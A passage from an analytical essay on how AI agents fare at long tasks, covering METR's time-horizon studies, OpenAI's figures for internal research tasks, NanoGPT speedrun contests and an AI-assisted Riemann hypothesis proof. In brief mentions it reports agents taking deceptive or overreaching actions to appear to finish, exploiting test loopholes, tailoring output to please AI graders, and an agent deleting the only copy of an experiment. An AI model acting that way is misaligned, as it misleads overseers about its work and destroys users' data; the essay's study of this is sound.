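Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models the researchers tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not chain more than six additions without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So one apparent limit on long work largely disappeared when developers changed how they train and run models. But adding up a list is very different from running a shop, and doing well at this test is at most a necessary condition for handling that kind of work.

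Two papers from the fall of 2026 refine the finding. Thomas Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured separate parts of such a task within the same runs. Adding blocks of text to the context harmed a model's count of which step it was on much more than its handling of each step. Losing track of the step and doing a step badly therefore seem to be different weaknesses.

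Sinha and colleagues' test had no outside world for mistakes to affect, so a corrected record was a better record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) looked at agents whose mistakes have lasting effects, and found that removing a mistake from the record makes the agent do worse if the damage is still there. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong file needs to know that the file is gone.

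The best evidence from realistic work comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, some as long as 200 steps. In the first two fields, people had judged every step right or wrong:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
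| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent still solves the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

With a 3% chance of a mistake at each step, an agent would complete a software task of average length, 28 steps, without a mistake about 43% of the time. After a mistake, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. The first mistake may not account for all of this increase, because errors would also cluster if some tasks, or parts of tasks, were harder than others. But when AI models classified the mistakes, the share they labeled as not caused by earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

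Agents recovered far more often in software engineering, even though they overlooked the mistake while reasoning in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests and error messages that revealed what the agents had missed. In computer use, agents usually noticed a problem but got too little feedback to fix it. Across all fields, agents caught their own mistakes in only about one in seven runs when nothing was visibly broken.

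This is a bad sign for work with delayed feedback, such as running a shop, where a bad stock order produces no error message. Most failed runs also ended without a warning. In software and computer use, the final step looked correct in 84% of failed runs. One run even counted as solved although the agent, having run out of disk space, had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Another model can sometimes provide the missing feedback. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, even the best found it in fewer than a third of cases. A much smaller model they trained on the labeled runs did better. When they used it to choose among several attempts at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one computer-use test, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test. Models can evidently learn to spot mistakes, at least in fields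 where people can label enough of them.

### Five explanations and how to separate them

Random errors and errors that feed on one another are two of at least five explanations for why agents do worse on longer tasks. They can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Why longer tasks may be harder | What would support it |
|---|---|
| They have vaguer goals and need more judgment | Among tasks of equal length, success falls as the goal gets vaguer |
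| They need specialized know-how | Success jumps when the agent gets an expert's notes |
| They have more steps, so more chances of a random error | Runs of the same task end differently, and extra attempts help |
| Long runs are unlike the model's training, and its own errors throw it off | A fresh copy does better when it takes over halfway with an accurate summary |
| They require managing time and effort | The agent does better when someone else sets its schedule |

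In most sets of repeated runs, the runs all end the same way, which is evidence against random error as the main cause. It is also hard to explain the large differences between fields, such as the much shorter horizons on tasks with a screen and mouse, by a fixed risk per minute of human time. A defender of that explanation could reply that an agent needs many more steps for a minute's worth of clicking than for a minute's worth of programming. This would account for the differences, but human time would then be a poor guide to the number of steps.

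On METR's original software tasks, each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, but in some fields length hardly matters. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left out any set of tasks on which each doubling multiplied the odds by less than 1.28 for most models, because a time horizon would mean little there. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found such a weak relationship for questions about videos.

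Missing know-how would explain why an agent fails at the same task every time, but this explanation is less convincing for METR's tasks than for a job that depends on how one laboratory or shop works. Although many of METR's longest tasks require cryptography or machine learning techniques that are hard to look up quickly, current models know these subjects very well.

A need for judgment would also produce consistent failures. A program grades even METR's longest tasks, but they often ask for a large piece of software or a series of experiments, in which an early design choice affects all the later work. The newest models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgment in METR's November 2026 update, which fits this explanation, although those tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

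Experiments by Sinha and colleagues directly support the fourth explanation, but their results also suggest that better training can remove much of the problem. There is less support for a simple version of this explanation, in which the model gets confused as its context window fills up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that agents' breakdowns while running a simulated vending-machine business had no clear connection to how full the window was.

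The least studied difficulty is managing time and effort. An agent can write a short function without planning, but in an eight-hour machine learning project it has to decide which experiments to use computing time for. Models are bad at estimating how long their work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach. They also stop too soon. In METR's tests of long optimization runs, agents often reported that they had finished before trying very hard, and the scaffold had to prompt them to continue.

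The best-supported explanations so far are that AI systems consistently fail at particular tasks and that they recover poorly without outside feedback. There is less evidence that the failures are pure bad luck, the problem that steadier execution would fix most directly. Researchers could test several of the other explanations cheaply by giving one group of agents an expert's notes and another group a schedule, then running each agent many times on the same long tasks.

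### Ten times longer, how much harder?

METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using records of which AI systems solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then comparing that difficulty with the time people take. They allowed the increase in difficulty to vary across task lengths to fit the data.

Difficulty for AI systems rose fairly steadily with the time a task took a person over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains. A curve with this flat section predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures the researchers used.

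The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the overall growth is still real. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its time horizon, their graph looked almost identical to METR's. Over the whole range, how long these software tasks take people is a good predictor of how difficult they are for AI systems.

The flat stretch matters more for predictions about longer tasks. Forecasts of year-long tasks assume that the relationship stays straight beyond the 30 hours or so that METR's 228 tasks cover, but nothing guarantees this. If the curve has another flat stretch beyond that range, agents could progress from week-long to month-long tasks very quickly. If it is steep, perhaps because month-long projects depend more on other people, progress could slow even if models kept improving at the same rate.

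### What more time and money buy

An agent could make up for some of its weaknesses by trying again or working for longer if length were the only obstacle. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that models do tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. A company could therefore buy about 30 attempts for the price of one person's work, but they wouldn't help with a task that the agent always fails.

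Working for longer has tended to help people more than agents. On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine learning research tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had little time and worse when both had more. PaperBench, a 2025 test, showed a similar reversal. METR (2026) measured where this reversal happens with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more for the same money below that budget, and the person does above it.

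METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight specialized chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

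METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve a version from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR repeated the measurements. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

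| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The true human cost may well be higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over a year thinking and talking about the contest. METR's setup also made the agents look expensive, since they had constant access to 32 chips and spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the total speedup much.

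METR explains the crossing by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so doubling its budget doesn't double its harvest. A person is slower but can reach more of the tree. The agents' behavior fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, most of which only adjusted settings such as the length of the last phase. The contest's maintainer called most of the agents' changes "fiddling with knobs", though he admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas for loading data faster. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one contributor said they were limited by ideas rather than computing power.

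The Decoder pointed out that METR hadn't tested the models released that summer. The AI company Prime Intellect tested them in a related contest that counts training steps instead of time and mainly restricts which parts of the training method contestants may change. Agents had already done well in that contest in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that, after two agents ran about 10,000 experiments, Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

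The later test, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covered 18 models in 153 runs, without internet access. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, about 41% of the way to the record, and 2,726 after 8.7 days, or 82%. Opus 4.8, one of the two best models in METR's test, went from 16% after one day to 39% after three. These are each model's best runs, and they lasted different lengths of time, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run would go. But they show that the best agents can now keep improving a result for more than a week, at least when a program can score every attempt.

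Prime Intellect also found that none of the runs had produced a fundamentally new method, and that the best results combined techniques similar to published ones. Such combinations may be enough for a long time in a contest with so much published research to draw on. In METR's records of the human contest, though, an invented change took about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as one copied from elsewhere. An agent that mostly recombines known methods would make the easier gains first and then be left with those that took people the most work.

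## Performance on work with no quick test of success

The agents in Prime Intellect's speedruns could keep improving for more than a week because a program scored every attempt. A shopkeeper has no such program, nor does a biologist choosing what to study. One way to test agents without one is to have experts grade their work by hand, as METR did for its November 2026 update. Another is to count how often agents succeed at work a company's own staff give them. OpenAI published such figures two days before METR's update.

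### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues gave models much longer software tasks, along with some work that calls for judgment and matters for automating AI research. In one task, a model has to design a new evaluation, meaning a test of what AI systems can do. A good design measures something worth knowing, is hard but not impossible, and leaves no easy way to cheat. No program can tell whether a design meets these criteria, so METR researchers score it. They know what they need because METR had itself run short of tests hard enough for the newest models.

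METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America, which gives both phrases, also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The current rating and the staff's view could both be true if a design can be competent without being one that METR would choose to build. METR's rating is the better guide to where the models stand, because "useful" can mean many things.

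The change over the year is real progress on work that no program can score. It's hard to say how much, because nobody can convert grades into doublings of a time horizon. Over the same year, at METR's latest rate, the horizon on its software tasks grew about tenfold.

A borderline grade on this kind of work is also less useful than a middling success rate on a checkable task, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker to pick out the good attempts. If a model produces a hundred designs and a researcher needs half an hour to read each, finding the best one takes 50 hours, which is more than a working week. People who are good at this work save their colleagues that time by discarding most of their own ideas before sharing them.

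In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Philosophy has no answer key, so such a test can only measure agreement with human ratings, and a model that understood an argument better than the raters would lose marks for it. The shortfall still counts against the models, because people do meet the standard.

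It is also easier to train a model to rate arguments than to design evaluations. Once reference ratings exist, a computer can instantly compare a model's scores with them. But someone qualified has to read each new evaluation design, which is one reason there is so little data. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

METR had seen the same division earlier in the year. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at challenges that need strategic judgment. The finding rests partly on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to finding a way to imitate sunlight. But agents were also weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent,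 so the lack of a quick test may not be the only reason they struggled.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its researchers actually gave to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI estimates, the share that agents completed on their own doubled from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work made a large difference. The table adds two figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) to the three that OpenAI puts first:

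| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at code for running models, even though such code either gives the right output or doesn't, and a programmer can measure its speed. This suggests that the lack of a quick test isn't the main difficulty. Agents did much better at communication. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69% for communication from August to October, compared with 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

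This could still fit the view that AI does best at checkable work. Code that serves a model to millions of people depends on one company's systems, which a newcomer might need months to learn. A written summary may count as a success if nobody complains. But judging by the figures, an agent's success seems to depend on more than whether a program can check its work, and knowing the workplace may matter about as much.

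The figures also provide almost no evidence about choosing what to research, because researchers rarely give agents that task. OpenAI's September report sorted the agents' work into six phases, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Use of agents increased across the stages of research between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers may have tried agents at planning and found them poor at it, or they may prefer to do the most interesting part of the job themselves.

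Agents also often needed help during a task. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that, in the six months before the September report, over half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A programmer who spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a day. But the agent couldn't have been trusted to do that task unsupervised, let alone a year's work.

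For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives their answers. Researchers working on pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said models had only helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

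These accounts may give the agents too little credit. Dunbar found that scientists can forget what colleagues contributed to a discovery, and they have even less reason to remember what a program contributed. But making a good suggestion after a person has chosen the problem and started the conversation is still far from setting a research direction.

OpenAI's researchers thought agents were worse than people at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop", which someone had to review closely before using it in a large experiment. According to TechRadar, work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that people still had a better sense of which ideas deserved attention, but the researcher had no confidence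 that this would last.

The same people value their agents highly. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Both questions were hypothetical, but the answers fit a division of labor in which agents do most of the building and people decide what to build, so an agent's poor judgment does less harm.

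### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours looks very low beside a time horizon of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the benchmark forecasts are badly misleading about real work. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Epoch AI gives each model a general capability score. Among models that METR had measured, five more points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so the score can be used to predict the horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured.
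2. Google and OpenAI have published how often their agents succeed at real tasks of different lengths. Google did so when it released Gemini 4 Argon, for a single period.
3. From these data, Naam finds the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.
4. The predicted horizons are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. That puts the predictions at roughly six hours and nine hours.

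On the same basis, the fast scenario in the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high.

Part of the gap comes from whose time the hours measure. METR's hours are those of newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the company's code. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, and points out that 33 and 41 are a good deal more than ten. Dividing Naam's gaps by that factor, and by the 5 and 18 at the two ends of METR's own comparison of contractors with maintainers, gives:

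| How much faster the expert is | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times | 7 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 18 times | 2 times | 2 times |

A tenfold difference therefore explains about two thirds of the gap, counted in doublings. The remaining three- or fourfold gap isn't much bigger than the uncertainty in METR's figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, its horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and slightly widen Naam's gap.

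METR checks its tasks, but a busy researcher may ask an agent for something ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools may also break. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for these problems, which is why it is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much. At an 80% threshold, however, a few bad requests can greatly shorten the horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On a curve as steep as the one in the earlier example of a 12-hour horizon, that makes the 80% horizon eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 40% shorter.

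Removing the unclear requests makes sense when using a benchmark to compare agents, but the resulting figure overstates how well they might do at open-ended work. Handling small ill-defined problems like these is part of that work. A good colleague who got an unclear request would ask what the researcher meant, or guess correctly from knowing the project.

Models differ in how well they handle such requests, and a newer model isn't always better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought AI developers had already overcome. This is one commentator's summary of mostly negative early reactions, but it is evidence against the idea that skill at difficult, checkable problems brings good sense with it.

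Selection also affects Naam's comparison, because agents attempt only the tasks that researchers choose to give them, and few people would ask an agent to decide a company's strategy for the next five years. If researchers mostly hand over work that they expect an agent to manage, the success rates are higher than they would be for research as a whole.

The gap also measures more than judgment. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, as Witkin objected, and more often requires using a scarce resource economically. Both differences would make real work harder even if the goal were perfectly clear. Benjamin Todd, whose estimate of 30 to 40 hours Naam attacks, had made a similar point. Todd's *The most important graph in AI* argues that so little work has been automated because real jobs are mostly ill-defined and depend on a lot of context, starting with working out what needs doing. Naam and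 Todd disagree more about how much the gap matters for forecasts than about whether it exists.

### When passing the tests is not enough

Another part of the gap comes from what counts as finished. In 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 requests for changes to two large open-source projects, and scored each attempt in two ways. Each change had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The person who originally made each change had also written tests for it, which the agent didn't see.

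The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, although with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 57%. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and asked whether the project could accept them without meaningful extra work. It couldn't have accepted any of them, including the four that had passed every test:

| Problem | Among 11 runs that failed the tests | Among 4 runs that passed |
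|---|---|---|
| The code didn't do its main job correctly | 100% | 25% |
| The agent had written too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation was missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| The code was hard to read or maintain, or had other faults | 64% | 50% |

The researchers guessed that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job, so about a third of the work remained even when the agent got the main part right. METR describes these times as very rough.

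Runs that passed the tests had nearly as many problems outside the main task, such as in documentation and code quality, as runs that failed them. Four runs are far too few to establish this, and a comparison of runs by one model can't show whether a more capable model would improve at both. The agent usually made decent though incomplete progress on the requirements the tests didn't cover, and METR thought performance on these might be improving about as fast as performance on the tests, but from a lower starting point. The two projects had unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold, so other agents on other software might have done better.

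Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the study is now mainly useful as a measure of how misleading a test can be. METR had hoped the study would help explain why experienced developers in one of its trials had worked more slowly with AI tools. Such trials have become harder to repeat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much the tools help. METR began looking at alternatives, such as automatic analysis of the records agents leave.

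METR's progress report for March to June found that newer agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it. When an agent can find a loophole in a test, a passing score is weaker evidence of success than it was in 2025, unless someone reads through the run.

In 2025, METR also raised the possibility that language models could act as judges, which would let developers train on qualities that ordinary tests can't measure, such as code readability. If that worked well, the difference between the two ways of scoring would be temporary. However, the model might learn to please the judge. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, whether or not it is what the user intended. Human readers can be fooled too, but developers can't have them review attempts by the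 million.

### How large the gap is and how fast it is changing

OpenAI's two success rates are enough for a rough curve of the kind METR uses. Taking tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours (the geometric means of the limits), the curve gives these horizons for OpenAI's own work:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes | 2.6 times |
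| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

METR's 50% horizon of a working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's, which is two hours and ten minutes. If experts are ten times as fast as newcomers, the remaining gap is less than twofold. This evidence suggests that agents perform at work roughly as METR's benchmark predicts, provided the work is the kind researchers hand over and a 50% failure rate is acceptable. The 80% horizons are far less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Each month also has only two success rates, which leaves no data to check the fit.

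The 50% horizon in the table doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Over seven months, it grew by a factor of 2.6, while METR's trend would give a factor of 3.8, so the ratio between the two horizons rose by nearly half. Naam found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI likewise grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, though both comparisons use the same company's data.

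If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, agents would reach a working week of OpenAI's own kind of work around the middle of 2028. At the rate in the 80% row, each doubling takes about 19 months, so reaching a working week at 80% reliability would take more than a decade. Two measurements taken seven months apart can't support either date, but the contrast explains how people who want an assistant for long tasks can find the same figures encouraging that discourage people who want to leave an agent alone with those tasks.

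OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may also come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated to agents. Real progress was slower than the growth rates suggest if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and faster if they began asking for harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could test this by keeping a few hundred of the requests from March, with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new model.

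In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, changing the treatment of human times moved the benchmark horizons a great deal but their doubling time by less than 10%. This suggests that the benchmark's growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, though the doubling time could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on harder tasks. Nearly the reverse is true of OpenAI's data, because the 46% success rate in October is a reasonable guide to what agents could do that month, while the trend comes from less than a year of data on a changing mix of tasks.

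Agents' skill carries over to research tasks that last a few hours, but it is reduced by a factor of two to forty, depending on whose hours one counts and how much reliability one needs. Agents are improving at these tasks, though probably more slowly than at METR's. No comparable trend has been measured for choosing a research direction or designing a test worth running. The only evidence is a grade that rose to borderline within a year and one or two researchers who credit an agent with part of an idea. That is enough to show that AI judgment has improved, but far too little to predict when it will match a good scientist's.

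## Mathematical problems solved with AI in days or weeks

A famous open problem in mathematics has a clear goal and a clear test of success, so only the method is unclear. In most long work all three are unclear, so when an AI agent does badly it's hard to tell which one caused the failure.

Understanding AI dates the run of AI results in mathematics from May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

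### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number X. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the formula's error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis states that all of these zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. If he was right, the error is never much larger than √X. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would be off by at most about a million.

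Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought it would take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. In October he suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

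In the summer of 2026, people at Anthropic asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It couldn't, but Anthropic reports that, as a by-product, it proved that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for a little over two fifths. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs of its own runs, records sixty launches and includes a section on starting over.

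The full proof took from October 6 to November 16. Alpöge's four-page note gives the main dates, which Mowshowitz and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) relay:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", and Alpöge began working in earnest |
| October 20 | Alpöge and Claude were trying various methods, including one based on how primes are distributed |
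| November 15 | They combined several methods and made the breakthrough |
| November 16 | They reached the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions |
| November 20 | Alpöge published the proof as computer code |

### Who chose the route and who found the steps

Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that his model was an argument from 1969, in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Polynomials play the part of whole numbers there. Stepanov wanted to limit the number N of solutions to an equation. He constructed a polynomial that was zero at every solution, and zero M times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

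N × M ≤ d

and N can be at most d/M. The limit gets tighter as M grows. To find out how many times over a polynomial is zero at some point, a mathematician takes its derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler "toy" problem, and he steered the search toward a setting where they might do so again. By his account, Claude then went far ahead of him. He singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain, which was about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a million when X is a trillion. The benefit of a longer chain grows in proportion to its length, but the chain also adds an error that grows with the square of the length, and the two balance at about √X. Alpöge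 wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that Claude had supplied tens of such steps.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes its central idea. In outline it goes like this:

1. The chain of lifts produces mathematical objects that are divisible by very high powers of certain primes.
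2. Other estimates show that the same objects are small. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than 1,000, and a version of that rule applies here. The objects can be both small and highly divisible only if a certain sum over the primes up to X exceeds its expected value by no more than about √X.
3. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum past this limit, so there are none.
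4. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either, apart from the well-understood family.

Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of this himself. He says in a footnote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them, based on a machine-written one, "might make zero sense". One specialist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the computer code was the only reason to take the note seriously.

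According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so outsiders can't check how he and Claude divided the work. He also works for the company that sells Claude, which may have biased his account. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The summer's attempt is consistent with that, since Claude fell well short when people simply asked it for a proof and succeeded when a specialist guided it. But the guidance may not explain the whole difference, because Alpöge could also build on OpenAI's October results and may have used a stronger model.

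### What Lean checks

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. Mathematicians have always had to check their work repeatedly for small errors, and *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean, introduced in 2013, relieves them of much of this. The author states a theorem at the top of a file, and the rest of the code proves it from a few basic axioms and Mathlib, a large library of theorems already proved in Lean. A program called the kernel then checks the argument and rejects any step that doesn't follow. It doesn't matter how the author found a step, so a model can make thousands of wrong guesses without harming the final result.

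Lean doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about. A file might prove an easier statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis, or assume the hardest part as an extra axiom. The checking program could also have a bug. These problems were hard to rule out by reading Alpöge's proof, which had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof addresses the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against bugs, he also ran independently written checkers. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Con-leche's makers have formally proved that it can't accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research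 Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof on November 21, a day after the release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). A physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely online, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, writes that the experts think everything has held up.

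Two months passed before a colleague found the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an automatic check would have found it at once. But people who check a proof by hand also learn why it works. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify Alpöge's proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says a version in ordinary language would run to 60,000 pages. Alpöge had said it would be unreadable at more than 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein explained the main argument in 15 steps. Two other projects, both with a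 lot of help from AI, wrote the proof out in 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but nobody has fully reviewed either version. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation from one estimate about primes, but it leaves out the proof of a key part of that estimate.

### Twelve years without AI

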